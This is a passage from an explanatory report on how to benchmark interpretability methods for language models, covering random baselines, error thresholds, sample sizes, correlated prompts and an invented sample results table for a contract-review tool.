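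A model with random weights is a more extreme control. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) gave 300 film reviews to a BERT model with random weights. A probe could still predict sentiment from the model's activations with some accuracy, presumably because even random weights preserve information about which words occur. Comparing the trained model with randomised copies removed some false findings from standard probing analyses. But Méloux and colleagues call this test "a very low bar", since an explanation may depend on the trained weights and still be wrong.

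Circuits also need random baselines. On multiple-choice questions, *Query Circuits* found that randomly constructed circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on its faithfulness measure, not 0. A circuit that scores 0.25 on those questions is therefore only about 0.05 to 0.15 above random.

These baselines should be calculated separately at each level. Mahale compared the discovered circuits with random ones of matching sizes. When all sizes were pooled, the random circuits disagreed less often (67.7 percent of pairs, against 73.2 percent), which made the discovery methods look worse than chance. Among circuits of the same size, the discovered ones disagreed less often (27.5 percent of pairs, against 42.3 percent). Large random circuits distorted the pooled figure because they touch every component of the model and so always give the same statement.

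The comparison should also include methods that someone might use instead. Martian, an interpretability company offering a $1 million prize for research in the field, warns against "grading on a curve", which means comparing interpretability methods only with one another. It wants comparisons with simple alternatives such as linear probes, better prompts and fine-tuning. For the contract tool, the obvious alternative is to ask the model which clauses it relied on.

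### A bar that fits the use

A method can do far better than chance and still be unfit for its purpose. Mahale's circuits overlapped about 45 times as much as random ones. But they were intended as evidence for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, and such evidence is of little use if a second competent analyst would report something else. Mahale therefore required the most common statement to come from at least 95, 90 or 80 percent of the settings, depending on how much disagreement is acceptable. It came from 41.1 percent of them, and even the vaguest statement Mahale tried, which had two possible versions, reached only 72.9 percent.

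Many other thresholds are conventions. Researchers often require a faithfulness of 80 percent, while Mechanistic Validity sets the threshold at 70 percent. Barez and colleagues, who propose their own evaluation framework, acknowledge that such thresholds may have no theoretical basis.

What the reviewer needs determines how accurate the contract tool must be. Suppose a contract has 50 clauses, and two of them affect the answer. If the tool misses 40 percent of the important clauses and flags 40 percent of the others, it does better than chance, but the reviewer has to reread about 20 clauses and will see both important ones only 36 percent of the time ($0.6^2$, if the errors are independent). If both error rates are 10 percent, the reviewer rereads about seven clauses and sees both important ones 81 percent of the time. That may be good enough for a first pass, but not for approving a contract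 without further review.

A benchmark must report the two error rates separately because the errors have different consequences and one kind of case may be much rarer than the other. In the Gemini tests, the windowed attention probe raised false alarms on 1.23 percent of harmless long inputs. If one long request in 10,000 is harmful, that is about 123 false alarms for each harmful request. The probe could still be used as a low-compute filter before a slower check, but it would be a poor basis for blocking users automatically.

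A proposed circuit can leave out components that matter or include ones that do not. A benchmark should also measure how ablating the circuit affects other tasks. Mechanistic Validity suggests that ablation should affect the target task more than three times as much as a related task. If ablation lowers accuracy by 60 points on the name task and 30 on a related one, the ratio is only 2, and the circuit may contain components that the model needs for many tasks.

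### What an average can hide

Suppose 90 percent of the prompts in a benchmark are short, with a faithfulness of 0.95, and 10 percent are long, with a faithfulness of 0.27. The average is

$$0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.27\approx0.88,$$

which passes a bar of 0.80. In fact, the long prompts could score −0.55, meaning that the explanation is worse than an empty circuit, and the average would still be 0.80. They would have to make up more than 22 percent of the benchmark before their score of 0.27 caused it to fail.

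The average also depends on the choice of weights. In OpenRouter's figures for November 2026, agentic accounts sent 21 percent of requests but 79 percent of tokens. If we treat their requests as the long ones, the same two scores average 0.81 when weighted by requests and 0.41 when weighted by tokens. The method therefore passes under the first weighting and fails under the second, though neither weighting is wrong. Reporting each level separately lets readers apply weights that suit their own use.

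The report should list the worst level's error rate separately, but that level may look worse than the others only by chance. If nine levels each have a true error rate of 10 percent and are each tested on 200 prompts, the highest observed rate will average about 13 percent. Rerunning the worst level on new prompts shows whether it is really worse.

### How many prompts are enough

If a method fails on 20 of 200 prompts, its observed error rate is 10 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of

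$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times0.9}{200}}\approx0.042.$$

The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 14 percent. Even with zero failures in 200 prompts, an error rate as high as about 1.5 percent remains plausible, which is the value of $p$ that satisfies $(1-p)^{200}=0.05$. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

How much a benchmark can show about each level depends on the number of prompts at that level. If only 20 of the 200 prompts are long, as in the 90–10 mixture, zero failures on the long prompts are compatible with an error rate of 14 percent. Habibi and colleagues used 20 prompts in each of five categories. Their models passed 75 percent of the time in one category and 70 percent in another, a difference of one prompt.

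Comparing two levels takes more data than measuring one. With about 200 separate prompts per level, a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in the error rate from 10 to 20 percent. For an increase from 10 to 15 percent, the same chance of detection requires about 680 prompts per level. Matched prompts usually reduce these numbers, which is another reason to change one thing at a time.

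All these calculations assume that prompts are independent, and prompts from the same template often succeed or fail together. If each template supplies $m$ prompts and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With ten templates of 20 prompts each and a correlation of 0.5 between results from the same template, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 10.5. The 200 prompts then carry as much information as 19 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 4 points to about 13. An increase of this size is realistic, since *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, reports that standard errors can more than triple after accounting for repeated sampling of the same item. The library implements statistical methods from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). For a template-based benchmark, adding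 templates usually helps more than filling existing ones with more names.

### A sample report

The following results for the contract tool are invented. At each level, the tester changes 200 clauses that affect the model's answer and 200 that do not, each in a different contract that the model reads correctly. The first number in each pair is the percentage of important clauses the tool missed, and the second is the percentage of unimportant clauses it wrongly named. If the tool fails on 12 or fewer of 200 clauses (6 percent), the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 10 percent.

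| Level | Model accuracy | Explanation from short, plain contracts | Method rerun at this level | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no negation | 98 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 12 / 9 |
| Short, negation | 95 | 5 / 4 | 4 / 3 | 15 / 10 |
| Long, no negation | 94 | 14 / 5 | 5 / 4 | 18 / 12 |
| Long, negation (held out) | 88 | 41 / 6 | 19 / 7 | 21 / 11 |

As a control, the tester also runs the method on a copy of the model with random weights and scores the resulting explanations against the real model's behaviour. If these explanations are wrong about half the time at every level, the method's success depends on what the model learned.

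If 90 percent of the contracts in use are short and each length is evenly split between negated and plain, the rerun method misses 4.4 percent of important clauses on average. That figure would pass. The table permits a narrower verdict:

> In model X, the rerun method meets the standard on short contracts and on long contracts without negated clauses. It fails on long contracts with negated clauses, where it misses about as many important clauses as asking the model does. The explanation found on short, plain contracts meets the standard only on short contracts. Other models and contracts over 5,000 words remain untested.

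The model answers 88 percent of questions correctly at the hardest level, and the test includes only contracts it reads correctly, so guessing probably doesn't explain the failure. The results don't show whether the method has trouble with negation at a distance or whether the model handles these contracts differently. An interchange intervention between long contracts with and without negation would be a sensible next experiment.

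Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* recommends this kind of partial verdict and rejects single summary scores, because two circuits with the same score can have very different weaknesses. For instance, Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the name circuit in GPT-2 small calls the evidence from interventions "causally suggestive" and the evidence that the circuit generalises "weak", and averaging the two would be uninformative.

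### Narrow explanations and realistic inputs

Researchers disagree about how much a result from a narrow test is worth. Some accept an explanation of a small, artificial task as long as its scope is clear. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose their copying task because it involves almost no meaning. They limit their conclusions accordingly and leave open whether the model specialises at particular token positions or in features inside a component. Mahale defends testing one task in one small model on the grounds that earlier work used the same setting, which makes the results comparable. Habibi and colleagues restrict their approach to tasks with a well-defined intended algorithm and make no claim about open-ended writing.

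Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* classifies such results as "validated (within scope)". One example is an account of how a toy transformer does modular addition, where counting wraps around as on a clock. Covering contracts as well would not make that account more correct. Researchers also used controlled prompts to find most of the mechanisms they now want to test elsewhere. The binding experiments could separate three lookup mechanisms only because every list was designed so that each mechanism would produce a different answer.

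Critics reply that the value of an explanation lies in what it tells us about new cases. Martian argues that most current findings have not been shown to hold beyond the narrow sets of inputs used to test them. For example, it says the name circuit explains how a model handles a template but not how it resolves pronouns in realistic text. Martian favours tests on code, with separate results for different domains and programming languages. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* proposes judging interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. Joshi and colleagues accept that weaker evidence may be enough for exploration, but argue that anyone deploying a method where safety is critical has to ask when it will fail.

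The dispute is largely about whether results on controlled prompts predict results in use. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of when mechanistic claims generalise. The paper mainly discusses generalising from one model to another, but the results on circuits and probes suggest that the field also lacks a theory of generalising from one kind of input to another. Until such a theory exists, someone who wants to know whether a method works on agent transcripts has to test it on them.

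Stating the scope is enough for a claim about how a model does a particular task, but not for oversight, because the person monitoring a model can't choose its inputs. The audit of 186 claims also suggests that scope statements tend to get lost. Narrow tests are still useful for oversight, mainly because they can rule methods out with little effort. If analysts can't agree on the name circuit in GPT-2 small, it would take strong evidence to justify relying on the same procedure in a much larger model, although Mahale did not test whether the problem persists in larger models.

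The two positions are compatible in practice. Martian also wants benchmarks with known mechanisms, which can show why a method fails. This is hard to establish on realistic inputs. Realistic inputs rarely come with a reference explanation, but a tester can still check an explanation's predictions. In the contract test, for example, a tester can change a clause and see whether the answer changes without knowing the model's full computation.
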